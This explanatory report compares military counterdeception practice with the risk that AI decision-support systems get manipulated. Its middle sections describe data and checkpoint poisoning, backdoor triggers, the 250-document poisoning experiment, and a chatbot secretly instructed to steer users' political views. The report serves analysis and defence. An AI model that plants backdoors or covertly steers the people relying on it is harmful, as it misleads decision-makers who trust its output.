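# Counterdeception Methods and the Detection of Manipulated AI Decision Support

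## Deception, counterdeception and AI advisers that can be manipulated

Counterdeception is the work of detecting an opponent's deception and limiting its effect. Military staffs and intelligence services learned it by dealing with double agents, dummy tanks, false radio traffic and planted documents. As of 2026, AI systems summarise, sort or rank a growing share of the information that reaches commanders and analysts, and an opponent who tampers with such a system can mislead its users without communicating with them directly. How much of the established practice applies to manipulated AI systems is an open question.

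Deception means giving an opponent false, misleading or selected true information so that they decide badly. NATO's deception doctrine, *AJP-3.10.2* (2023), defines it as "deliberate measures to mislead targeted decision-makers" into behaviour that suits the commander's objectives. By this definition, a lie that everyone believes but nobody acts on has failed. Bruce, who worked on the problem as a CIA analyst in the 1980s, also counts material that is "true but tailored" as deception in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (2020). Such deception is hard to detect in practice, because checking each item for accuracy will not expose a deception built from accurate items.

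Denial means preventing an opponent from collecting intelligence, for example by covering a missile with a tarpaulin. Deception means presenting a false picture, such as a plywood missile in the next field. The two usually go together because a false picture lasts longer when the target cannot see the true one.

The target is the person or organisation that the deceiver wants to mislead. Under *JP 3-13.4*, the US joint doctrine on military deception, this is the adversary decision-maker with the authority to make the decision the deceiver wants, not the sentry who spots a decoy missile or the analyst who reports it. The sentry and analyst are part of a channel, which is any route by which information reaches the target. Agents, satellites, radio intercepts, newspapers and AI systems are all channels.

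NATO assigns the detection of deception to the intelligence staff and the response to the operations staff. Its own deception planners may lend their expertise but should not lead this work, because doing both jobs could confuse their own plans. A staff that has seen through a deception may pretend to be fooled so that the adversary keeps putting effort into a plan that no longer works. US doctrine calls this offensive counterdeception (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). Victims who detect a deception therefore often have good reason to keep quiet about it, so the public record will underrepresent such cases.

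### How a deception runs

*After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024) says that planners ask what the adversary should see, what they should think when they see it, and what they should do as a result. Planners work through these questions in reverse, starting with the action (or inaction) they want, then identifying the belief that would produce it, and only then deciding what to show the adversary.

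The 1991 Gulf War, which NATO uses as a worked case, shows the order in which a deception is planned. The coalition wanted the Iraqi army to stay where it was, with its best divisions, the Republican Guard, in reserve. To keep it there, the planners used the story of an attack on Kuwait from the east, with a landing from the sea. Iraqi commanders already expected something similar, and they thought the desert to the west was too hard to navigate, as it was for an army without satellite positioning. The planners therefore only had to reinforce an existing belief, which NATO doctrine holds is much easier than changing one.

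The coalition then fed its story to the Iraqis through several channels. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, believed that the Iraqi command took much of its intelligence from Western news media, and reporters got plenty of access to US Marines preparing for a landing. The coalition also used dummy positions, recorded noise, imitated radio signatures and some real fighting to support the same story in the east. Meanwhile, air and artillery strikes blinded the Iraqis everywhere except along the lines of sight that the coalition had left open. By the time the ground offensive began, a deception force of some 20,000 was facing about 80,000 Iraqi troops, and the main force had moved around to the west. Much of what the Iraqis saw was real, including the Marines and their training.

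The last step is feedback. The deceiver's intelligence staff watches to learn whether the target has accepted the story, rejected it or started pretending to believe it. To help them tell, NATO's planners write down in advance the reaction they want to each event. This need for feedback may lead the deceiver to protect the enemy's means of gathering intelligence. If the story travels by radio, for instance, the deceiver must make sure that its own side doesn't jam or bomb the enemy's listening posts.

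US doctrine, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, lists ways a deception can fail. The target may never receive the story, not believe it, be unable to act, hesitate, do something unforeseen, or discover the deception. Several of these failures require no vigilance from the target, so a failed deception is not by itself evidence that anyone detected it.

### What AI advisers do in 2026

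An AI adviser is an AI system that summarises, classifies, predicts or recommends for a human who decides; military writers call it AI decision support. The best-documented one is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. It combines separate data streams and intelligence reports for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system's users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. It also reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. These figures come from officials promoting their own programme, and they measure volume rather than how often the system was right.

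The system is also spreading beyond targeting. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes its use for logistics, readiness and budgeting, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the Marine Corps opened it to every command.

Israel's Lavender is a second case, known mainly through disaffected military sources who talked to +972 Magazine. According to the passage quoted in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists of people to kill in Gaza without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen a name or to look at the raw intelligence behind it. One source described the humans as a "rubber stamp". *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) adds Russia and China to the states adopting such systems, and mentions reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

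NATO's doctrine allows an AI adviser to be either a channel for deception or its target, since a footnote defines the decision-maker whom a deception targets as a person or an artificial intelligence. With Maven and Lavender, a human formally decides, which makes the adviser a channel, though the distinction is weaker where the human approves its output without examining it. An analyst can check a satellite's evidence against other kinds of evidence, but an adviser that fuses everything delivers a conclusion, so a fault in it can distort the interpretation of a dozen reliable sources at once.

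### Four places where an adversary can interfere

**Training data.** A model learns its behaviour from examples, and large language models get most of theirs from the public web, where anyone can publish. Developers then train the model further on smaller, more selective datasets, partly produced by outside contractors, and an adversary might gain access to those too. Planting material in any of this data is called poisoning, as is planting it in the sources that a finished model consults.

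A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it does with any input. An attacker who can alter or replace the file that stores them can manipulate the model without touching its training data. Many organisations start from a model that others have trained and shared, so several parties may have handled the file before it reaches them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as separate threats to coding agents, the AI systems that write and run software. Either can lead the agent to execute an attacker's code.

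Many AI advisers look up documents or take in live images and signals before they answer. A sound model can still mislead its users if it accurately summarises a forged report. This kind of deception is old, but a decoy such as a plywood missile now has to fool an image classifier. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* distinguishes operational poisoning, which affects military sensors and targeting systems, from the poisoning of civilian data and content, and warns that mixed datasets blur the distinction.

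The supplier of an AI adviser usually gives it plain-language instructions, called a system prompt, which the software places before every question. These instructions state what the system is for, which sources to prefer and what to leave out. Users seldom see them. A person with permission to edit them can change the adviser's behavior within minutes and change it back just as quickly, and inspecting the weights or the training data would not reveal the edit.

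Distinguishing the four matters because each calls for a different search. An investigator who finds no tampering in a model's weights still knows nothing about the documents the model read this morning. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, puts a feature that all four share at the centre of the problem. Unlike propaganda, which has to reach people and persuade them, poisoning reaches them through a tool they already trust, and they may never see the material that influenced it.

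### Backdoors, triggers and the 250-document study

A language model might answer English questions in English but switch to German whenever a certain meaningless word appears in the question. This hidden behavior is a backdoor, which intelligence bodies also call a Trojan, and the meaningless word is its trigger. A trigger can also be a topic or a situation. Hershkovitz treats manipulations that lie dormant until a crisis as a separate problem, because an adversary can plant them in advance and defenders cannot be sure that a model behaving normally is free of them.

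Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the German example in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* to test whether their findings from a cruder backdoor held for a different kind of behaviour. They measured how often the model switched to German when the trigger was present, and how often it stayed in English when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar word. The poisoned models scored high on all three measures, so a user who came close to the trigger by accident would usually have noticed nothing.

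Their main experiment, with the cruder backdoor, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data. This reassured the makers of large models, because even a tenth of a percent of a huge collection is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained each size on the amount of text that earlier research had found best for it, about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into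 each collection and ran every combination three times with different random starts, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers implanted a crude behaviour, training the models to produce gibberish when they encountered a trigger. They then gave each finished model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next, which rises sharply when text becomes random. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. The largest model was just as vulnerable even though it was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

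A smaller set of experiments gave similar results for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Its success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

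This result means that military users cannot assume the sheer volume of an AI adviser's training data will dilute the poison. It falls far short of showing that 250 web pages could distort an intelligence estimate. Gibberish is obvious at once, whereas a useful deception would need fluent, plausible and slightly wrong judgements on one subject, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether subtler behaviour takes more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive all the later training that a commercial model goes through. In the German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic, in its own account of the study, adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models (13 billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026), and that an attacker's real difficulty is getting chosen documents into the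 training data.

Popular accounts tend to drop these limits. In Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, Mark Ginsberg cites the study as proof that 250 documents can "compromise a large model" and says that only a full retraining would repair the damage. The German result gives some reason to doubt that full retraining is the only repair, at least for simple backdoors.

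### What has actually happened

Few incidents have been documented, and some of those are research demonstrations. Hershkovitz offers four cases. In 2016, users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, quickly pushed it into behaviour its makers had not wanted. This was a real attack, but not a subtle one. The 2023 work on Wikipedia and LAION, a public collection of captioned images, was a feasibility study. Souly and colleagues cite its estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. The 2018 warfarin case was also research and involved no patients. It showed that small changes to medical data could make a model misjudge doses of the blood-thinning drug. Only the remaining case, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of propaganda sites, involves a state-linked operation.

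Ginsberg also reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found Pravda pages there, along with material from the Russian broadcaster RT and from Glassbridge, an influence operation close to the Chinese government. One widely used model reproduced some of this material almost word for word when prompted. State propaganda therefore does get into training data and leave traces in model weights. However, a model's ability to recite propaganda on request does not show whether that propaganda changes its answers to neutral questions.

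None of Hershkovitz's four cases came through a supplier's instructions. The nearest public example is from May 2025, when xAI announced that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. As far as anyone has said, no foreign adversary was involved.

There is no publicly known case of a poisoned military or intelligence AI adviser. Ginsberg, who would have had every reason to cite one, writes only that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed that the United States covertly poison its adversaries' AI, but he pointed to no operation that anyone has carried out. The lack of known cases is weak evidence either way,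 because an attacker would keep such an operation secret, a victim who had found it might prefer to exploit it, and a victim who had not found it would have nothing to report.

### A lying agent and a poisoned model

Most counterdeception methods were developed with people in mind, particularly the double agent, who works for one service while pretending to work for another. A double agent lies knowingly and has to keep what he knows separate from what he is supposed to know, for months or years, under questioning from people who may already suspect him. He forgets details, has a controller to meet, and has a motive that somebody might discover. Interrogators and case officers look for the resulting strain and sometimes find it.

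A poisoned model may have none of a human liar's strain, so an investigator cannot count on finding it. In the gibberish experiment, the model was not holding back a true account. Training had tied an output to an input, and the model produced that output by the same kind of calculation as every other. The intention to deceive belonged to whoever wrote the documents, perhaps years earlier and in another country. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, and that the fine-tuned ones did about as well as clean models on standard tests of ability. These findings concern outputs, and something inside the network may still look different, which is what detection tools search for. A model trained to pursue a goal and hide it could also be more like the human liar.

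A manipulated AI adviser may be more like an honest courier carrying a forged letter than like a liar. The courier would pass any test of sincerity because he is sincere. Intelligence services have dealt with deceived sources for as long as with deceitful ones. The methods that worked on deceived sources focus on the letter and its origin, with little attention to the courier's demeanor, and these methods seem more likely to transfer to AI advisers.

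A deceiver also tends to get less feedback from poisoning an AI adviser than from running a double agent. The questions that the other side asks a double agent reveal what that side believes and what worries it, so the deceiver can change the story from week to week. Someone who plants documents in a training collection has to fix the lie in advance and may never learn whether it worked. The poisoner can test the lie if the adviser is built on a commercial model open to the public, but has almost no way to check it if the model runs only on a classified network.

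The defender also gains an advantage, because an intelligence service that holds a model's weights can test it in ways it cannot test a suspected human agent. It can make a thousand copies of the model, put the same question to each with one word changed, and compare the answers, and none of the copies will retain any memory of the test.

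## How often targets have caught deception, and why they miss it

Someone has to suspect a source before testing it, and wartime experience suggests that suspicion seldom comes in time. The figures most often cited for this come from *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969), a study of surprise and deception in the wars of 1914 to 1968. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) used them to support a psychological account of why intelligence analysts are so easy to fool.

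Heuer's summary covers 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where somebody tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited something the target already believed. No attacker kept its plans perfectly secret. Every target had some more or less specific warning, but it usually made no difference.

A 91% success rate across at most 68 attempts leaves at most about six failures. Targets may have detected even fewer deceptions, since some may have failed for other reasons.

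### How Whaley chose and scored his cases

Only six of Whaley's cases were already labelled as deceptions. He found the others by looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise and following up even faint hints, a rule he worked out about halfway through the research. This is a good way to uncover forgotten deceptions, but it probably inflates the success rate. A successful deception surprises its victim, and that surprise would have drawn Whaley's attention. If the target ignored the deception or saw through it, the result may look like an ordinary battle, which the rule would not have led him to examine.

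Whaley acknowledged that his data also underrepresented operations with neither surprise nor deception. These made up only two of his 23 operations at the level of grand strategy, which were mostly the opening attacks of wars, but he thought a complete inventory would put the share at a third to a half. Adding the missing operations would not change the 91% success rate, because nobody attempted deception in them, but it would lower any estimate of how common deception is. Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* tested that estimate with a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30 to 53% of operations, where earlier work had put it above 80%. No one has yet checked the success rate in a similar way.

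Whaley's wider count, covering 168 battles in 17 wars, appears in the editor's introduction to Davis and Grabo's *Deception*, a paper for a 1972 seminar sponsored by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Deception was the main cause of, or a significant factor in, 82% of the strategic surprises and 57% of the tactical ones. These percentages show how many surprised armies had been deceived, but a defender needs to know how many deceived armies noticed.

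The wider set does include battles without surprise for comparison. Attackers lost one of the 50 battles in which they achieved intense surprise and 30 of the 50 fought without initial surprise. Some of that difference may come from the quality of the armies, since a well-run staff is likely to be better at both deceiving and fighting.

The 68 cases are also not all independent. Whaley counts the German offensive of 10 May 1940 three times, once each for the Netherlands, Belgium and France, and counts the invasions of Denmark and Norway, launched on a single day, as two cases. If a deception succeeded against one of these countries, it was more likely to succeed against its neighbours too.

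Whaley's scoring could be generous. COCKADE was an Allied effort in 1943 to make Germany expect landings in western Europe that year. Whaley credited it with tying down about 30 of the nearly 50 German divisions in France and the Low Countries, although Germany had good reason to garrison that coast without any deception. He also credited Churchill's interest in the "soft underbelly" of Europe with keeping German divisions in the Balkans, while calling it moot whether Churchill had intended that result. NATO's definition of deception requires deliberate measures, so an accidental effect would not count. If Whaley judged the other cases the same way, some of the successes he counted may be deployments that Germany would have made anyway.

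The finding about existing beliefs does not establish that exploiting a target's beliefs makes deception more likely to work. That would require comparing how often successful and failed deceptions exploited them, and the sample includes at most six failures, which is too few to establish this. It is also easy to find an earlier belief that a deception matched once it has worked.

Given these caveats, the evidence supports a more modest conclusion than the 91% figure suggests. Many disasters happened despite warnings, and deceivers did not need perfect secrecy to succeed.

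### How targets absorb contrary evidence

Heuer first points out that analysts tend to see a problem early, when the evidence is thin and confusing, and that their superiors want an interpretation within two or three days. The less clear the evidence, the more an analyst's interpretation depends on what he or she expected to see. Heuer cites experiments by Bruner and Potter in which people who first saw a blurred image had trouble recognising it even after it became clearer. An analyst who has followed a crisis from its first day may therefore be at a disadvantage to a colleague who starts later, with better information.

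After that, new evidence arrives in small pieces. A single report is rarely strong enough to overturn an established view, so the analyst explains it away or treats it as a minor exception, then does the same with the next one. Heuer describes a US postmortem on the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, in which analysts recalled hastily comparing each day's reports with the previous day's instead of considering the accumulated evidence as a whole.

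An analyst who dismisses each weak report on the day it arrives can miss how strong the evidence is when the reports are combined. Suppose ten independent reports arrive over a month, and each is twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if none is. One such report justifies only a small change of mind, but all ten together are 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely if an attack is coming.

According to Heuer, people have more confidence in a conclusion drawn from a few reports that agree than in one drawn from a larger body of evidence with some contradictions. This helps a deceiver who controls only two or three channels and can make them agree. Analysts also tend to treat a source as either reliable or worthless. If an argument depends on three independent reports, each with an 80% chance of being accurate, the chance that all three are accurate is 51%. An analyst who has accepted each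 report as reliable may feel far more certain than that.

Organisations strengthen these habits. Once analysts have committed a judgement to paper, they and their service have an interest in defending it.

In the extreme case, the British wanted the Germans to notice a deception. During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled German agents in Britain and used them to send false reports. The British decided to discredit one of these agents, hoping to make the others look more trustworthy. They had him behave in ways that should have exposed him. Heuer, drawing on the account by John Masterman, who helped run the system, writes that the Germans would not believe the agent had changed sides, however blatant his actions became.

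Targets can miss deception without being stubborn, because past experience can give them good reason to believe it. Davis and Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government, describe how the Soviet Union announced a series of military exercises in the summer of 1968 as cover for its preparations to invade Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts reported the exercises as genuine because for years the Soviet Union had announced its major exercises in Europe, and an exercise of some kind had always followed. Some postmortems still described the exercises as if they had taken place, with details taken from the Soviet press.

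The analysts in 1968 relied on a track record, which is a sensible way to decide whom to trust. The same method can fail with an AI adviser, because one with a backdoor can answer thousands of routine questions honestly, and users cannot tell from that record how it will answer when the trigger appears.

Most of Heuer's evidence came from laboratory experiments, and he conceded that it is hard to prove that a particular historical mistake had a particular psychological cause. He had discussed the findings with experienced analysts on training courses, and they broadly recognised the patterns. He had also repeated several of the experiments in class, but only informally and with small groups.

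He also doubted two obvious remedies. Collecting more information generally makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate, because they fit the new material into the picture they already have. Telling them to be more alert to deception can backfire, because a suspicious analyst discounts more of the evidence and relies more on prior beliefs. If the deceiver has built the story around those beliefs, the true reports will look false. Alert staffs also reject genuine material, as several did in Whaley's cases of war plans that fell into enemy hands.

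### Three deceptions that failed

Whaley later studied failed deceptions separately in *When Deception Fails*, which covers 60 case studies, according to the library lending service Hoopla. That is about ten times as many failures as the 68 cases can have contained, which suggests that failures are not especially rare for someone who looks for them.

Later historians usually judge COCKADE a failure, although Whaley gave it credit in 1969. The Allies wanted to hold German divisions in the west and draw the German air force into a large battle over the Channel. The Germans mostly declined to fight that battle, and during 1943 they moved divisions from France to other fronts. They seem to have doubted that the Allies were ready to land in France that year. If so, their preconceptions, which usually help a deceiver, protected them instead, and they may have avoided the trap without detecting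 the deception. Heuer's account predicts that a false story that has to change the target's mind will meet the same resistance as a true warning.

A CIA deception before the Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961 collapsed because it concerned something the other side knew firsthand. Two days before the landing, Cuban exiles working for the CIA bombed Cuban airfields in planes painted to look like Castro's. One pilot then flew to Miami and said he had defected from the Cuban air force. The CIA hoped this would mislead foreign opinion about American involvement, but the Cuban government knew what aircraft it owned and denounced the story at once. Reporters noticed that the pilot's bomber had a solid metal nose, while Castro's had clear plastic ones, and that its guns had not been fired. Anyone could compare the plane with photographs of the real ones.

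In 1962, the Soviet Union issued false and misleading statements about its shipments to Cuba and hid the missiles below decks. Davis and Grabo call the execution superb and report that no specific leak revealed the plan or the cargo. The Soviet denials were believable partly because Moscow rarely told direct lies to an American president. In September, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base such missiles in Cuba. In October, a U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites.

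The American estimators had been as attached to their expectations as many of the victims in Whaley's collection. But the United States kept photographing Cuba after its analysts had reached a conclusion, and the Soviet Union could not feed false material into that channel. The pictures also left little room for interpretation, whereas Heuer's mechanism works best on ambiguous evidence. The United States still discovered the missiles only after some had reached Cuba, so the deception had given the Soviet Union some time.

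In both Cuban cases, general wariness seems to have mattered less than a physical object that someone could inspect without relying on the deceiver's account. Users of an AI adviser have equivalent evidence only if they can still see the raw reports and images and are willing to look at them.

### Whether people check what a machine tells them

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

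Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. The instruments were accurate for everyone, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students also followed the aid's wrong recommendations when the instruments contradicted them.

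Horowitz and Kahn studied the question with a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, and some then saw a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make soldiers more trusting of an AI adviser.

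Both experiments predate the AI advisers in use in 2026. The 1999 experiment used a simple monitoring aid, and participants in the 2024 experiment received a brief suggestion about a picture. Current systems can explain their advice and answer objections. Neither study included serving intelligence analysts, who might be more careful, or an adversary who chooses when the machine will be wrong. Experiments that combine analysts, current models and deliberately planted errors would be better evidence, but few, if any, are public.

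The older results are still worrying because the conditions favoured the participants. The students had accurate instruments in view and only needed to look at them. An analyst who receives a fused assessment may have to open a dozen reports to do the same check, often under time pressure. The Israeli officers who used Lavender were reportedly not required to check.

### Eight weeks of covert steering

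A large experiment from November 2026 tested the effects of secretly editing a chatbot's instructions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

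One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's existing opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to raise the subject only in passing, when there was a natural opening in the conversation. The second group used the ordinary chatbot throughout. The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one final conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

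The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also translated these results into votes on a hypothetical ballot proposal for payments of $1,500 a month. The covert campaign gained 1 percentage point and the open conversation gained 21. The uncertainty range for the covert campaign runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so its true effect on votes could be zero.

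Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the service for all three groups, but by the end 40% of the covert group still hadn't seen it mentioned. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of that group's conversations. By contrast, during the May 2025 incident, Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once.

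The scarcity of covert arguments does not fully explain their small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received them was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest openings, but did not change their minds any more. The arguments were also short. The sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

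This is reassuring about a chatbot that slips politics into everyday conversation, but much less so about an AI adviser. An analyst who works on a country's missile forces will ask the adviser about them all day, so an adversary who has manipulated it on that subject does not have to wait for the subject to come up. A smaller test by the same team comes closer to this situation. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

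The results on detection are mixed. Users of the covert chatbot reported more bias or attempted persuasion than the control group did, but only by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it. However, they trusted their chatbot as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. A 0.13-point difference would be nearly impossible to see in one person. The researchers could measure it because they had more than a thousand users and a comparison group. An organisation that gives everyone the same adviser would have no comparison group.

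Noticing an attempt at persuasion did not protect people much either. Participants easily recognised that the open conversation was trying to change their minds, rating it 1.55 standard deviations higher on this than a conversation about autumn, but it still moved them. Strong effects from such conversations are common in surveys. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Labels do not seem to help much. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer, even though most participants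 believed the labels.

An attempt to persuade differs from a false report. People can know that an argument is one-sided and still reasonably decide that it is good. An analyst who discovers that an adviser works for an adversary has a much stronger reason to discard what it says, and nobody in these experiments was in that position. The participants in Velez and colleagues' study also knew that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded than ordinary users.

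The covert chatbot also had the harder of Heuer's two tasks, because it always argued against what the user already thought. A military deceiver would usually prefer to confirm the target's beliefs, as the coalition did with the Iraqi command in 1991. An adviser manipulated in this way would tell analysts they were right, and might not measurably change their opinions. The damage would come later, when a true warning failed to change their minds.

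## Base rates and the cost of false alarms

Targets also make the opposite mistake of taking honest information for a trick. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed war plans reached the enemy before an attack, and Heuer notes that the targets judged them badly. They were right about only one, whereas random guessing would have averaged five. They believed all five sets of plans that the attacker had fabricated and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fabrications.

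Both errors probably have the same cause. Deceivers write false plans to match what the target expects, and real plans often depend on surprising the target. A staff that judges documents by its own expectations will therefore tend to accept false plans and reject real ones. Luck is a less likely explanation. If the targets had picked four plans to reject at random, all four would have been genuine only about once in 42 tries.

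Staffs probably recognise genuine plans more often than one time in five, because Whaley mostly collected surprises. A staff that believes a genuine plan prepares for the attack, which makes the case less likely to enter his collection. The even split between real and false plans in the sample also does not establish the base rate, which is how common fakes are among captured plans in general.

### How the CIA came to distrust Yuri Nosenko

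Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States shortly after President Kennedy's assassination. According to The Washington Times (2023), James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, and his staff thought Moscow had sent Nosenko to mislead the Americans about the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had encouraged such suspicion by arguing that any later defectors would be plants sent to discredit him.

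The CIA kept Nosenko in solitary confinement for 1,277 days, and he stuck to his story. The Washington Times (2007) attributes the request to confine him to David Murphy, who ran the CIA's Soviet Russia Division. Popular accounts blame Angleton, but Tennent Bagley, one of the officers who pressed the case against Nosenko, later wrote that Angleton had not ordered it.

The CIA's internal study *The Monster Plot* (1976) takes its title from the agency's nickname for the theory of a vast Soviet deception. Its chapters on the damage, which the CIA (2019) declassified, describe how Nosenko suggested two old friends as possible recruits, a senior United Nations official in New York and a Soviet diplomat in Paris. The CIA had reliable, independent information that both might be open to an approach. Bagley's division treated this confirmation as a reason to suspect that the KGB was offering the two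 men as bait.

Officers also held inconsistencies in Nosenko's story against him. Under the laws of probability, confirmation and its absence cannot both be evidence of deception. If confirmation is more likely when a source is false, then a lack of confirmation must be less likely when the source is false, and should count in the source's favour. Heuer, who cites the Nosenko case, writes that the deception hypothesis becomes "almost immune to disconfirmation" once an analyst has assumed it. The theory also ruled out the usual check on a source, comparison with independent ones, because no source was independent if Moscow directed everybody.

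The theory harmed the CIA's best supply of information by making volunteers look like plants. Almost all of the agency's inside sources on Soviet and Warsaw Pact strategy between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered. According to the study, "Nobody knows" how many more agents the CIA might have gained by treating volunteers better. The study is hostile to its subjects, calling some of their thinking paranoid, and it acknowledges that there was no time for a broad review of the files. But the CIA's inspector general had already reached a similar view in 1968, blaming the division's problems on its preoccupation with Nosenko.

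The affair also made the CIA less receptive to later warnings. Bruce recalls that when the White House and Congress pressed the agency to take Soviet deception seriously in the 1980s, senior operations officers were still recovering from the Angleton years and resisted. They thought the threat was imaginary and that fear of it had already done real harm.

### Israel's suspicion of Sadat

On 9 November 1977, Egypt's President Anwar Sadat announced that he would go to the Israeli parliament in search of peace. Israeli military intelligence thought this was most likely a deception to cover preparations for an attack. The chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, gave the same warning in a newspaper interview, and JTA's *Begin Offers Sadat Choice of Two Dates to Address the Knesset* reported that the defence minister was furious with him for not clearing it first.

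The suspicion was wrong but understandable. No Arab leader had ever made a public visit to Israel, so analysts had almost no record of such offers to consult. They did have a vivid record of deception. Yossi Alpher, an Israeli intelligence officer at the time, recalls in *We Downplayed the Signs of Peace, Then Downplayed the Signs of War* (2023) that the head of military intelligence called war unlikely right up to the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. Heuer would also expect a recent and memorable deception to make analysts overestimate the chance of another.

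Better evidence existed, but the people making the estimate may not have had it. A document list in Israel State Archives' *No More War* (2017) records that Foreign Minister Moshe Dayan had secretly met Egypt's deputy prime minister in Morocco in September and heard that Sadat was willing to talk. The generals seem to have known less. In minutes quoted by Ynet's *Hours after Sadat visit, IDF generals questioned Egypt's intentions*, the intelligence chief told colleagues after the visit that they knew very little about the leaders' private conversations.

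Even then, the generals could not agree whether the visit was a brilliant ruse, according to the IDF Archives' *Egypt's President Sadat visit in Israel, November 1977*. Gur reported an instruction to prepare the units that maintained Israel's war reserves. On 24 November, the ministers who had met the Egyptians concluded that Egypt genuinely wanted an agreement. The two countries signed a peace treaty in March 1979.

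This false alarm did far less harm than the CIA's because Israel did not treat the suspicion as certain. The government invited Sadat, listened to him and kept its army ready. If it had refused the visit until military intelligence was satisfied, it might have lost the chance to make peace.

### Why alertness alone does not help

Heuer gives several reasons why analysts might see deception that is not there. Successful deceptions are easier to remember than the many occasions when nobody attempted one. Deception is also a satisfying explanation, because it lets the analyst interpret accidents, blunders and disobeyed orders as parts of a single plan by an enemy already considered devious. Intelligence officers also tend to admire a colleague who detects a deception.

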